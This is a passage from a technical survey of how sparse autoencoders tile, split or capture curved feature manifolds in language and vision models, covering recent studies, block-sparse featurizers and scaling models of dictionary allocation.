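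TopK has a different limitation, because k is fixed and some features need more dimensions than others. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial clusters of different dimensions, in which TopK had large errors on clusters with more than k dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU adapted to some extent. In a second experiment, with clusters in a plane, flat boundaries could not separate one cluster from the others. Neither ReLU nor JumpReLU had a latent that matched that cluster, and TopK also struggled with it.

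Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each latent has a learned prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype. The sparsemax function then turns these distances into non-negative activations that sum to one, most of which can be exactly zero. A latent is active only near its prototype, so the tiling of a manifold follows almost directly from SpaDE's design.

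They count tiling as a success because they judge an autoencoder partly by whether individual latents respond to a single concept. In their tests on an image model and a small language model trained on formal languages, tiling made latents more specific. If the aim is instead to find one object that corresponds to the whole curve, tiling leaves more pieces to reassemble.

### Spheres and shells

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured how the loss falls as trained autoencoders get wider. They used ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents tiled a circle more and more finely. The loss fell slightly each time and levelled off only after dozens of latents, much as it does with an ideal encoder.

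They then trained autoencoders on the surfaces of unit spheres in more dimensions. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. In 6 to 8 dimensions, it fell roughly as n to the power −0.05 between n = 100 and n = 10,000 latents, so a hundred times as many latents reduced it by about 21%.

The slow decline makes sense geometrically. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes twice as many latents on a circle, but about 64 times as many on the surface of a sphere in seven dimensions. The decline can't continue indefinitely, because the L1 loss on points of length one is at least λ − λ²/4 (0.0975 here) for any dictionary. A power law can therefore describe only part of the loss curve.

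The result changed when Michaud and colleagues let the distance from zero vary between 0.5 and 2, which turns each sphere into a thick shell. The loss stopped falling once the autoencoder had about twice as many latents as the shape had dimensions. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way. The researchers think the latents probably form a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. They consider shells more realistic than hollow spheres because real features vary in strength, and they call this probably the strongest argument that curved features will not take up most of a large dictionary.

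They don't explain why tiling stops, and the loss alone can't be the reason. Doubling a point's distance from zero doubles the activations needed to reproduce it, so with ideal activations, finer tiling would save the same proportion on a shell as on a sphere. Dorrell's analysis implies the same, since a shell has as many rays as a sphere.

We suspect the encoder is the cause, but nobody seems to have tested this. A narrow arc requires a high threshold, and a fixed threshold gives a different arc at every distance from zero. Suppose a ReLU latent on a flat ring has a threshold that gives it an arc of 20 degrees to either side at radius 1. At radius 2, its arc extends 62 degrees to either side, and below radius 0.94 it is never active. If many such latents tile the ring and reconstruct it correctly at radius 1, we calculate that their reconstruction at radius 2 is about 24 times the correct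 length. With JumpReLU, it is about 2.2 times the correct length. Other latents could correct this only by pointing the opposite way, which would add to the sparsity penalty.

A threshold of zero avoids the problem, because each latent then covers exactly half of the directions at every distance. But with zero thresholds, extra latents are useless. Suppose that such a dictionary reconstructs every point of a shell in D dimensions exactly. Subtracting the reconstruction of −x from that of x gives

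(w₁ · x) d₁ + (w₂ · x) d₂ + (w₃ · x) d₃ + … = 2x

where wᵢ is a latent's encoder weights and dᵢ is its decoder direction, as before. Because this holds for every x, the dot products wᵢ · dᵢ must add up to 2D. The decoder directions have length one, so the lengths of the encoder weights must add up to at least 2D as well. A latent's average activation over the shell is proportional to the length of its weights, which puts a lower limit on the penalty. The 2D latents along the axes reach this limit exactly, so no larger dictionary can beat them.

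This matches the number of latents at which Michaud and colleagues saw the loss level off. The explanation is incomplete because it assumes exact reconstruction and doesn't rule out useful mixtures of zero and nonzero thresholds. Training could also fail to find a better solution. One could test the conjecture by running sparse coding, which solves for the best activations directly, on the same shells. If the encoder is responsible, tiling should resume. It should also resume with TopK if k is smaller than the number of dimensions, since wedges don't depend on distance from zero.

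The shells also differ from the features researchers have found in language models in that they surround zero on all sides, whereas the weekday feature looks more like a cone. Michaud and colleagues are unsure what would happen with curves that ripple through many dimensions, like the character-count curve.

Ripples probably make tiling more advantageous. The example curve from the discussion of character counts combines three frequencies in six dimensions. Twelve latents along its axes would need an average total activation of 2.21, compared with 1.27 for four latents on a circle. Tiling with unlimited latents would reduce both to 1. The possible reduction depends on how many dimensions the curve spans, but the number of latents needed depends mainly on its length. This curve is only 2.16 times as long as the circle.

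### Older theories of tiling

Tiling also appears in models that have no decoder and no sparsity penalty. In 2018, Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues derived it for networks meant to resemble those in the brain. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) reviews the idea. The network should give similar outputs to similar inputs, where similarity is the dot product, and no output may be negative. If two inputs are less similar than a set threshold, their outputs should be perpendicular. Non-negative outputs are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so distant points on a manifold must use separate units, while neighbouring points can share some.

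In similarity matching, the best solution for a circle gives each unit one arc that overlaps with its neighbours' arcs. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) reports that with an unlimited number of units, the activation across each arc is a cosine with the bottom cut off, and that similar results hold for spheres and for rotations in three dimensions. A ReLU latent also has this shape on a circle, but because its encoder can produce no other shape rather than because the shape is optimal. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) trains a similarity-matching network on one input at a time, and its units tile evenly and unevenly sampled rings, as well as four clusters placed around a ring.

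These results make it less likely that tiling is an artifact of one training loss. They don't show that a language model has narrow features, since the networks tiled rings of two-dimensional points that contained no categories.

Work on images treated the tiles as useful in themselves. Sparse coding of natural images produces small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and scale. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) treats these patches as landmarks on a four-dimensional manifold. An edge in an image rarely matches a landmark exactly, so a few neighbouring patches combine to represent the position between them, as the two active latents do on our circle. If only one landmark may be active, sparse coding amounts to clustering, as *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) points out.

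The latents in a learned dictionary are listed in no meaningful order, so the list doesn't show which ones are neighbours. Chen and colleagues identify the neighbours from movement, because a point that moves smoothly activates neighbouring landmarks one after another. In a demonstration with 300 landmarks on a flat disc, they looked for weighted sums of the activations that changed as steadily as possible while a point moved in a straight line. Two of these sums were enough to give the position of a single point.

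Tiling a curve need not destroy information about it if we can identify which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish dictionaries whose directions span a manifold's subspace from dictionaries whose elements are sample points on the manifold. Standard sparse autoencoders are designed to represent features as directions, but when they tile a curve, their latents behave much more like sample points.

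## How trained sparse autoencoders divide curved features

The dictionaries discussed so far were either ideal or small ones trained on a single shape. Bhalla and colleagues studied autoencoders that reconstruct many curved features at once, first in artificial data and then in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the autoencoders trained on Llama neither keep a curve together nor cut it into clean pieces. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has since developed an alternative to sparse autoencoders.

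### Capture, shattering and dilution

An autoencoder captures a manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed group S of latents, no more numerous than the manifold's span dimension, that reconstructs every point x on the manifold almost exactly:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where the sum runs over the latents in S

The same few latents are used all along the curve, and only their activations change.

Tiling takes one of two forms. In shattering, different stretches of the manifold activate almost disjoint sets of latents, as when each weekday has its own latent. In dilution, the active sets overlap heavily, but accounting for the whole manifold takes more latents than the span dimension. For example, one point might activate five latents, and the next might activate four of those and a new one.

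The definition of capture is stricter than it looks because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Two perpendicular latents span the plane of a circle, but if the circle is centred on zero, they can exactly reconstruct only a quarter of it, and we calculate that they account for at best half of its variance. Exact reconstruction takes three latents, which is more than the definition allows. In general, a manifold centred on zero needs at least one more latent than the number of dimensions in the space it spans.

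### The subspace recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from good reconstruction under certain conditions. The main one concerns the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its decoder directions. Suppose that

1. the manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions,
2. some group of k latents has decoder directions that span exactly this subspace, and
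3. μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is small, an idealised sparse decoder that uses this dictionary captures the manifold with an error of the same order. In this theorem, k is the span dimension, so the coherence must be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions.

The third condition rules out tiling. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, which is above 1/3. More generally, a k-dimensional subspace can contain at most k directions that meet the condition. The theorem therefore applies to dictionaries that already contain the right group of latents and no extra ones in the same subspace. It gives no reason to expect training to produce such a dictionary.

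Published dictionaries can fail the condition by a wide margin. The clusters that Engels and colleagues found in their Mistral 7B autoencoder are linked by cosine similarities of at least 0.5 between dictionary elements, and one pair that similar anywhere in the dictionary violates the condition for every k above 1.

The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the vector, refits the amounts, and repeats with the remainder. Unlike a trained encoder, which makes only one pass, this procedure can search and use negative amounts. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but the theorem puts no limit on its size.

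They rule out one alternative, a dictionary of sample points whose activations must sum to one, as in SpaDE. If an activation vector is the sum of a weekday and a month, each sample point has to stand for a particular combination, such as a Tuesday in March. Covering all the combinations takes 7 × 12 = 84 sample points, whereas an autoencoder that adds directions can represent them with 7 + 12 = 19 latents.

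### An artificial mixture of 48 manifolds

To see which regime training leads to, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from known manifolds. They used 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight types of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments). They centred each manifold, scaled it to the same average size and placed it at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise.

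They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these sums, with nine values of k from 3 to 25. Here k is the number of latents active at once, so a low k means a sparser code. (The paper describes raising k as "increasing sparsity", which is easy to misread.)

They measured capture with a restricted R²:

1. Take the data points in which a given manifold is present.
2. Choose the decoder direction that explains most of the manifold's true contribution, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
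3. Set all other latents to zero, decode, and compute the share of the manifold's variance that the result accounts for.

A score near 1 when n equals the span dimension would indicate capture. The score was highest near k = 4 and fell at lower and higher k. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes, with shattering at low k, capture at intermediate k, and dilution at high k, where many redundant latents are active on each point.

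The middle regime is probably only partial capture. By our count, the eight types of shape span 2.6 dimensions on average, so locating one point on each of four manifolds takes about ten numbers, but with k = 4 the autoencoder has only four. Also, all 48 manifolds are centred on zero, so none can strictly meet the definition.

With k = 3, there are fewer active latents than manifolds in each sum, so some latents have to represent several manifolds at once. Bhalla and colleagues report that unrelated manifolds share latents at low k, which is a different failure from dividing one manifold into pieces.

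The benchmark may also be easier than a language model because it has little of the crowding that superposition involves. By our count, the 48 manifolds together span at most 126 of the 128 available dimensions. Their subspaces still overlap because they are placed at random.

### Five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues took activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 entries. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text:

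- the standard kind, with an L1 penalty,
- JumpReLU,
- TopK,
- BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens and not a fixed number per token, and
- Matryoshka, which arranges its latents in nested groups.

The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the dimension of the vectors. All except the standard autoencoders had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. The researchers analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, and 16 of the 25 listed configurations did.

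They then collected activation vectors for nine quantities, mostly from templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" or "They are {age} years old." For each quantity they added latents one at a time, as in the artificial benchmark, and measured how much of the variance the group explained. Averaged over quantities and autoencoders, the explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well past the span dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

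The late plateau is good evidence against capture, since a small group of latents that spanned the whole manifold would have produced an early one. It is weaker evidence about why the plateau comes late. Nobody knows a manifold's true contribution in a real model, so the measurement includes anything else that varies between prompts. For two of the nine quantities, formality and sentence length, the prompts were ordinary sentences on many subjects, and the extra latents could represent those subjects.

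The average also mixes curved shapes with nearly straight ones. Bhalla and colleagues list temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, and political bias as a one-dimensional continuum. As we saw earlier, an autoencoder can tile a straight line that does not pass through the autoencoder's constant vector, so a late plateau does not require curvature.

### Tuning curves

The plateau shows that many latents are involved, but not how they divide the feature. To find out, Bhalla and colleagues plotted each latent's activation against the quantity. Neuroscientists call this kind of plot a tuning curve when it describes a neuron. Most of the latents had smooth, hill-shaped curves that covered a limited range and overlapped with their neighbours', much like those of the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

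In most of the autoencoders, some latents were active on all years with the same last digit, while others depended on the decade. A last-digit latent does not cover a single stretch of the curve of years. But if the model places the last digit on a circle with a period of ten, the years 1903, 1913 and 1923 share a position on that circle, and the latent covers one stretch of it.

This code can identify any of 200 years with 30 latents, ten for the last digit and twenty for the decade, whereas one latent per year would take 200. The latents necessarily overlap in the years they respond to, because every year activates one of each kind.

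For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space containing the circle and coloured each point by its most active latent. The space divided into regions for different days. The boundaries formed wedges for TopK autoencoders and flat cuts for L1 autoencoders, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis of receptive fields predicts. Most of the sampled points are not activation vectors that the model produces, so these maps describe the encoder more than the model.

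### Regrouping latents with an Ising model

If a curve is spread over many latents, one could try to recover it by working out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They reduce each latent to sᵢ = +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit the distribution

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j affect each other's chances of being active when all the others are held fixed, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent in that sense. A positive coupling means that the latents tend to be active together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other.

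The signs give a working test for the three regimes. For a group of latents G, let ρ be the average sign of all its couplings, and choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1.

| Regime | Size of the group | Average sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the span dimension | ρ ≥ τ: the latents are active together |
| Shattering | Much larger | ρ ≤ −τ: they exclude each other |
| Dilution | Much larger | Between −τ and τ: mixed |

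The "dilution" category contains some orderly codes, such as the 30 latents for last digits and decades. The ten digit latents exclude one another, and so do the twenty decade latents, which gives 235 negative pairs. Each digit latent occurs together with each decade latent, which gives 200 positive pairs. The average sign is −0.08, so the group counts as diluted, although nothing in it is redundant. Bhalla and colleagues describe dilution as having no coherent organising principle, which would be wrong for this code.

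To find groups without labels, they fit the couplings, ignore their signs, and use a standard algorithm to divide the latents into strongly coupled communities. They keep the communities whose activations vary in only a few dimensions. On the artificial data, this worked best with k between about 8 and 16, although capture was best at k = 4. On a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this group as a hypothesis, and interventions would be needed to show that the model uses it.

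The method should have more trouble with shattering than with dilution. In that autoencoder, 64 of the 32,768 latents are active per token, so an average latent is active on one token in 512. Two unrelated latents would be active together about four times in a million tokens, and two that exclude each other never would be. That difference is hard to detect among half a billion pairs, while latents that overlap are much easier to find.

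A coupling doesn't always show whether two latents share a manifold, either. It excludes indirect links, where two latents activate together only because of a third. But if texts about thunder usually mention lightning, the latents for thunder and lightning could have a strong direct coupling without lying on a common curve.

### Why cosine similarity can fail here and work elsewhere

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether two latents belong together. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when the other is) separated the manifolds most cleanly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activations both failed. Yet Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

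The comparison was small. It used the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), so only nine of the 36 pairs of latents came from the same manifold. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the couplings, so the test gives little reason to prefer the couplings, which are more elaborate.

Choosing three latents also puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Clustering can join all seven weekday latents through chains of neighbours, but Monday, Wednesday and Friday alone include no neighbours. No pair looks related, because the similarity is −0.22 for latents two days apart and −0.90 for those three days apart. Greedy selection, as in the restricted R², makes widely spaced choices like this more likely, because it picks each new latent to explain what the earlier ones don't.

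The circle's position also affects how easy it is to cluster latents by cosine similarity. If the circle's centre is as far from zero as its radius, all decoder directions share a component, and the similarities for latents one, two and three days apart become 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, which makes clustering much easier. The circle's position could well vary between models, layers and autoencoders.

The two studies also set different standards for cosine clustering. Engels and colleagues needed it to work only occasionally, while Bhalla and colleagues tested whether it would group the latents of three given manifolds. A method that misses most manifolds can therefore meet the first standard but not the second.

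### Labels, stability and steering

Researchers usually label latents one at a time, each from the text that activates it most strongly. When latents tile a curve, these labels are accurate but incomplete. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, for example, the latent at one end of the temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the latent at the other end is labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Neither label shows that the two latents mark positions on the same scale.

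Tiling could also explain why autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different latents. A circle has no preferred starting point, so two training runs can divide it at different places and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by matching latents between their autoencoders as closely as possible. The decoder directions matched poorly and the activations on random text only slightly better, but the activations on points from a single manifold matched well. They conclude that the geometry is stable across autoencoders even though the individual latents differ.

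That fits the explanation, but the autoencoders differed in architecture as well as in their random starting values, so some of the mismatch comes from the architectures. The explanation also should not apply to every feature. For example, the seven weekdays fix seven rays, so two runs that both give each day a latent should find nearly the same directions.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, often the decoder direction of one latent. On a curve, this moves the point in a straight line off the manifold. If the model is at Monday on a weekday circle of radius 1 and we add Tuesday's direction with strength 1, the result is halfway from Monday to Tuesday in angle, but 1.8 from the centre. With strength 5, it covers 85% of the angle but is 5.7 from the centre. Landing on Tuesday would also require turning Monday's latent off, and in a diluted code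 we would have to adjust several latents together.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why steering with single latents has worked poorly. Their steering experiments don't test that idea, because they moved activation vectors between the average positions for different values and did not use latents. The model's output changed smoothly along these paths, which supports steering along the manifold but doesn't show why single latents do badly.

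### Learning groups of directions from the start

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that regrouping latents after training is a workaround. In *Structuring Sparsity*, an overlapping team at Goodfire (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) then built block-sparse featurizers, autoencoders whose basic unit is a small group of directions, called a block. The reconstruction is a trainable version of the sum of multidimensional features that Engels and colleagues proposed. Each block has b decoder directions, and the encoder gives it a vector of b numbers. In two of the three versions, the encoder keeps only the k blocks with the longest vectors. The third shrinks every vector and sets the short ones to zero. A vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the point lies.

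Two design choices are meant to reduce tiling. First, sparsity is measured by the number of active blocks, not active directions, so spreading a circle over many narrow blocks doesn't make the code sparser. Second, the coefficients on a block's directions can be negative. ReLU would limit a block with two directions to a wedge of its plane, so a full circle would need several blocks. When Fel and colleagues allowed negative coefficients and selected whole blocks in a related method called SMixAE, its recovery of artificial manifolds rose from an R² of 0.71 to 0.85.

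Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that, on an artificial mixture of manifolds, the three block-sparse versions recovered each manifold with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97. An ordinary TopK autoencoder reached about 0.53 using its best group of directions, with as many directions as one block has. The gap is large, but the researchers generated the data in exactly the way the new method assumes.

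The true features of a real model aren't known, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from needing fewer bits to specify which ones are active. We calculate that picking 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, whereas picking 48 separate directions out of 12,288 takes about 449. For DINOv3, a vision model, the autoencoder version with perpendicular directions in each block gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The version without that constraint did best with one to three, so in some settings single directions did at least as well as larger blocks. Fel and colleagues note that description length changes little around the best block sizes, and they trust only the general trend.

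The blocks used an average of between two and four dimensions, even with 16 available. If each block holds one whole concept, this is an estimate of how many dimensions visual concepts have.

The clearest example is InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which separate neurons respond to curves at different angles. Each ordinary latent also responds to only some of the angles, but one block was active at every angle. As the angle changed, the block's contribution traced a closed curve, and three frequencies accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. This is the same kind of rippled loop as our example curve for character counts. In SDXL, an image generator, moving around inside a single block produced pretzels of many shapes. The evidence for SDXL is mainly example images.

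### Tests outside Goodfire

Jerpelea and Ananthram of Columbia University tested the version with perpendicular directions in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026). They mixed 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time, and trained 256 three-dimensional blocks. For comparison, they trained an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters and then grouped its latents in two ways. The table shows the average R² for each feature.

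| Method | Features active independently | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, ungrouped | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The ungrouped row compares single directions with three-dimensional blocks, so the grouped rows are a fairer comparison. The advantage over the better grouped row is 0.12 when features are independent and 0.18 when they are correlated. Partial correlation, like an Ising coupling, removes indirect links, which may be why it works better with correlated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram earlier tried Ising-style couplings on autoencoders for vision models, "without great success".

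Using blocks does not eliminate splitting. Over ten training runs, a single block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus, but other shapes were sometimes divided between two blocks. The two blocks covered nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold's subspace, so each held some of the coordinates for the whole shape, whereas narrow latents cover different stretches of the manifold. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this, and when eight blocks were active instead of four, every feature was split.

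Since each feature had a block to itself in at least one run, the splits seem to come from training rather than from the features' shapes. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that the blocks that split a feature begin to learn it at about the same time and then diverge, though they don't fully understand why. They added a rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together until one of them takes over, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. In real vision models, most features were still split across several blocks.

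Chang and Krutsylo (2026) start from a similar problem in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*. They used labelled objects in photographs to decide how to initialize each block and what it should learn. Language models then judged whether the images that activated a block most strongly had something specific in common. The models were not told which method had produced which images. They found a specific commonality in 93% of the image pairs from the new method, and in 68% of those from ordinary blocks trained on the same labels without the guided start. So having room for a whole concept in one block does not ensure that the concept ends up there. The new method requires knowing the concepts in advance, which limits its use for finding unknown ones.

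All of these results concern artificial data or images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are the wrong unit for language, where features may be hierarchical or unfold over time. An informal model card on Hugging Face, *bsf_070926*, describes one attempt to use blocks on layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 blocks of 64 dimensions. The blocks explain 86.5% of the variance, which is unsurprising because the 16 blocks active on each token supply 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as the activation vector has. Only 362 blocks are ever used, and about eight that are always active carry half of the signal.

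This was a single run with blocks far larger than the two to four dimensions that worked best for images, so it is weak evidence about smaller blocks. A more informative test would train small blocks on a model where researchers have already mapped a curve, such as the weekday circle in Mistral 7B, and check whether one block represents the whole curve.

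## How many features a dictionary has found

The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are ever active. The model could have far fewer than 12 million features at that layer, because one curved feature can take up many latents. It could also have more, because the dictionary misses some features.

### Latents, irreducible features and degrees of freedom

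We could count latents, irreducible features or degrees of freedom. The number of latents is a property of the dictionary, and the number of irreducible features is meant to be a property of the model. Degrees of freedom are the quantities that can vary within a feature, including its strength, so an ordinary one-dimensional feature has one.

| | Weekdays in GPT-2 | Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
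|---|---|---|
| Latents | 1 or 10, depending on the dictionary | 10 |
| Irreducible features | 1 | 1 |
| Degrees of freedom | 2 (angle and strength) | 2 (count and strength) |
| Span dimension at fixed strength | 2 | About 6 |

The weekday latents come from *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, an Alignment Forum post that compares autoencoders of several sizes. The smallest, with 768 latents, had one weekday latent, active on all seven days. The largest, with 98,304, had ten, one for each day and three that were active on every day.

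The two entries of "1" depend on the stricter reading of the mixture clause. Under the printed formula, both features are reducible, and the definition gives no rule for how many parts to count. The degrees of freedom are also debatable for weekdays, since the angle takes only seven values and we could call it a choice among seven options. They are more certain for character counts. As Gurnee and colleagues found, only two or three of the ten activations are above zero at a time, and the count and its strength largely determine them, so they have fewer than ten degrees of freedom.

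Nobody can yet give the second or third total for a whole dictionary, because that requires grouping the latents correctly. The calendar post clustered decoder directions and found the single-year latents as a group, but not the weekdays or the months. Engels and colleagues found all three groups in an autoencoder for a neighbouring layer, using a different clustering method. A count of irreducible features would therefore depend on the clustering as well as the model.

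### Feature splitting

The change from one weekday latent to ten is an example of feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million.

The cone described earlier explains the first stage for weekdays. A single latent does best by pointing along the cone's axis, which represents "some weekday" without specifying which. The single weekday latent in the smallest GPT-2 dictionary does lie near the mean of all the weekday latents. With seven latents, each can point at a different day. However, the largest dictionary still has three general latents alongside the specific ones.

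Larger dictionaries also contain latents for subjects that smaller ones miss. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger autoencoders, but no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. The reconstruction may still contain the information when a latent is missing, because several latents can specify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

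More latents can mean new features, finer descriptions of old ones, or both. The finer descriptions are difficult to count. Eleven San Francisco latents might correspond to eleven things the model treats separately, or they might be arbitrary slices of a continuous range.

### Slices or subtypes

One test is to look for gaps in the density of activation vectors. If the vectors form separate clusters and each latent covers one of them, the latents follow divisions that exist independently of the autoencoder. Weekdays pass this test, since Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters after removing variation due to the surrounding text. Character counts seem to fail it, because noise makes neighbouring counts overlap. But a gap may come from the text and not from the model. No day name falls between Monday and Tuesday, so the gap there doesn't show how the model would treat a day between them.

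Another test is whether the latents have distinct downstream effects. It compares two pairs of points, with the same distance between the points in each pair. One pair straddles the boundary between two latents, and the other lies within the range of one latent. If the boundary matters to the model, replacing one point with the other should change the output more for the first pair. The steering experiments on weekdays come close to this test, and the output changes in steps, as we would expect of seven subtypes. For character counts, we saw no sign that the boundary heads respond differently at the divisions between latents, but nobody seems to have compared matched pairs of points.

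A third test is whether the boundaries recur when we train another dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues point out that they need not recur on a manifold. The calendar post compared dictionaries of different sizes, which is a related test. Latents for single days formed clusters across sizes, so every dictionary that split the week into days split it the same way. Most year latents, however, covered ranges of years, or patterns such as the starts and ends of decades, and only the largest dictionaries had more than a few latents for single years. This looks more like slicing, although the post does not measure how closely the ranges agree.

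The character-count latents that Gurnee and colleagues found also recur across dictionary sizes, apart from splitting by line width. This splitting reflects another degree of freedom rather than a finer division of the count.

Cosine similarity makes it easy to overestimate how often latents recur across dictionaries. On a circle with seven evenly spaced latents, any other direction lies within 26 degrees of one of them, so its best match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. With 24 latents, the minimum is 0.99. Two unrelated tilings would therefore look almost identical by this measure. It is better to compare the offset between matched latents with the spacing between neighbours. On a circle, the offset should average a quarter of the spacing if the boundaries are arbitrary.

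Boundaries can also recur on a continuum if the curve has ends or if some stretches are more common than others, because either one determines the best places to cut. We could check for this by training on text with a different mix of values, which should move arbitrary boundaries with the density but not those at real gaps.

### Sharing latents among features

Splitting has a cost if it uses latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem, adapting Ari Brill's account of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then a sum over features,

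p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and L(n) is the loss on a feature with n latents. The best dictionary divides its N latents so as to make this sum as small as possible.

If every feature needs exactly one latent, the solution is simple: give one each to the N most common features. If the features are manifolds, a second or hundredth latent for a common feature may reduce the loss more than a first latent for a rare one. Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws, with features numbered from most to least common:

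pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and L(n) ∝ n^−β

A large α means that frequencies fall quickly down the list, and a small β means that the loss on each feature falls slowly as it gets more latents. At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever we put it. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The dictionary finds features up to about the rank where nᵢ drops to one. If γ is below 1, most of the latents go to the long tail of rarer features. If γ is above 1, the sum of i^−γ converges, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets.

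| | β greater than α | β less than α |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | ∝ N | ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Total loss | ∝ N^−α | ∝ N^−β |
| Frequency of the rarest feature found | ∝ N^−(1+α) | ∝ N^−(1+β) |

We added the last row, which follows from the first. Because the loss follows a power law in both cases, a smooth scaling curve does not show which case applies.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the number of features found grows as N^0.8, so a dictionary with 100 times as many latents finds about 40 times as many features. We calculate that the most common feature would then take about 22% of the latents in a very large dictionary.

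One manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold, every other feature needed exactly one latent, and α was 0.5. With β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million or so latents went to the manifold. Frequency falls so steeply that the three-millionth feature is about five billion times rarer than the first, so even a tiny improvement in reconstructing the first reduces the average loss more than representing the three-millionth would.

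We get nearly the same result, 2.9 million, by setting β to 0.05 and equating the two gains by hand, so the result follows directly from the assumptions. The assumption that the manifold's power law holds up to 97 million latents is doubtful, because that is far beyond the range in which Michaud and colleagues measured it on toy spheres.

### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know how often real features occur, which determines α, or what shapes those features have, which determines β. Their main reason for optimism is the earlier result on shells, where tiling stopped once the feature's strength varied.

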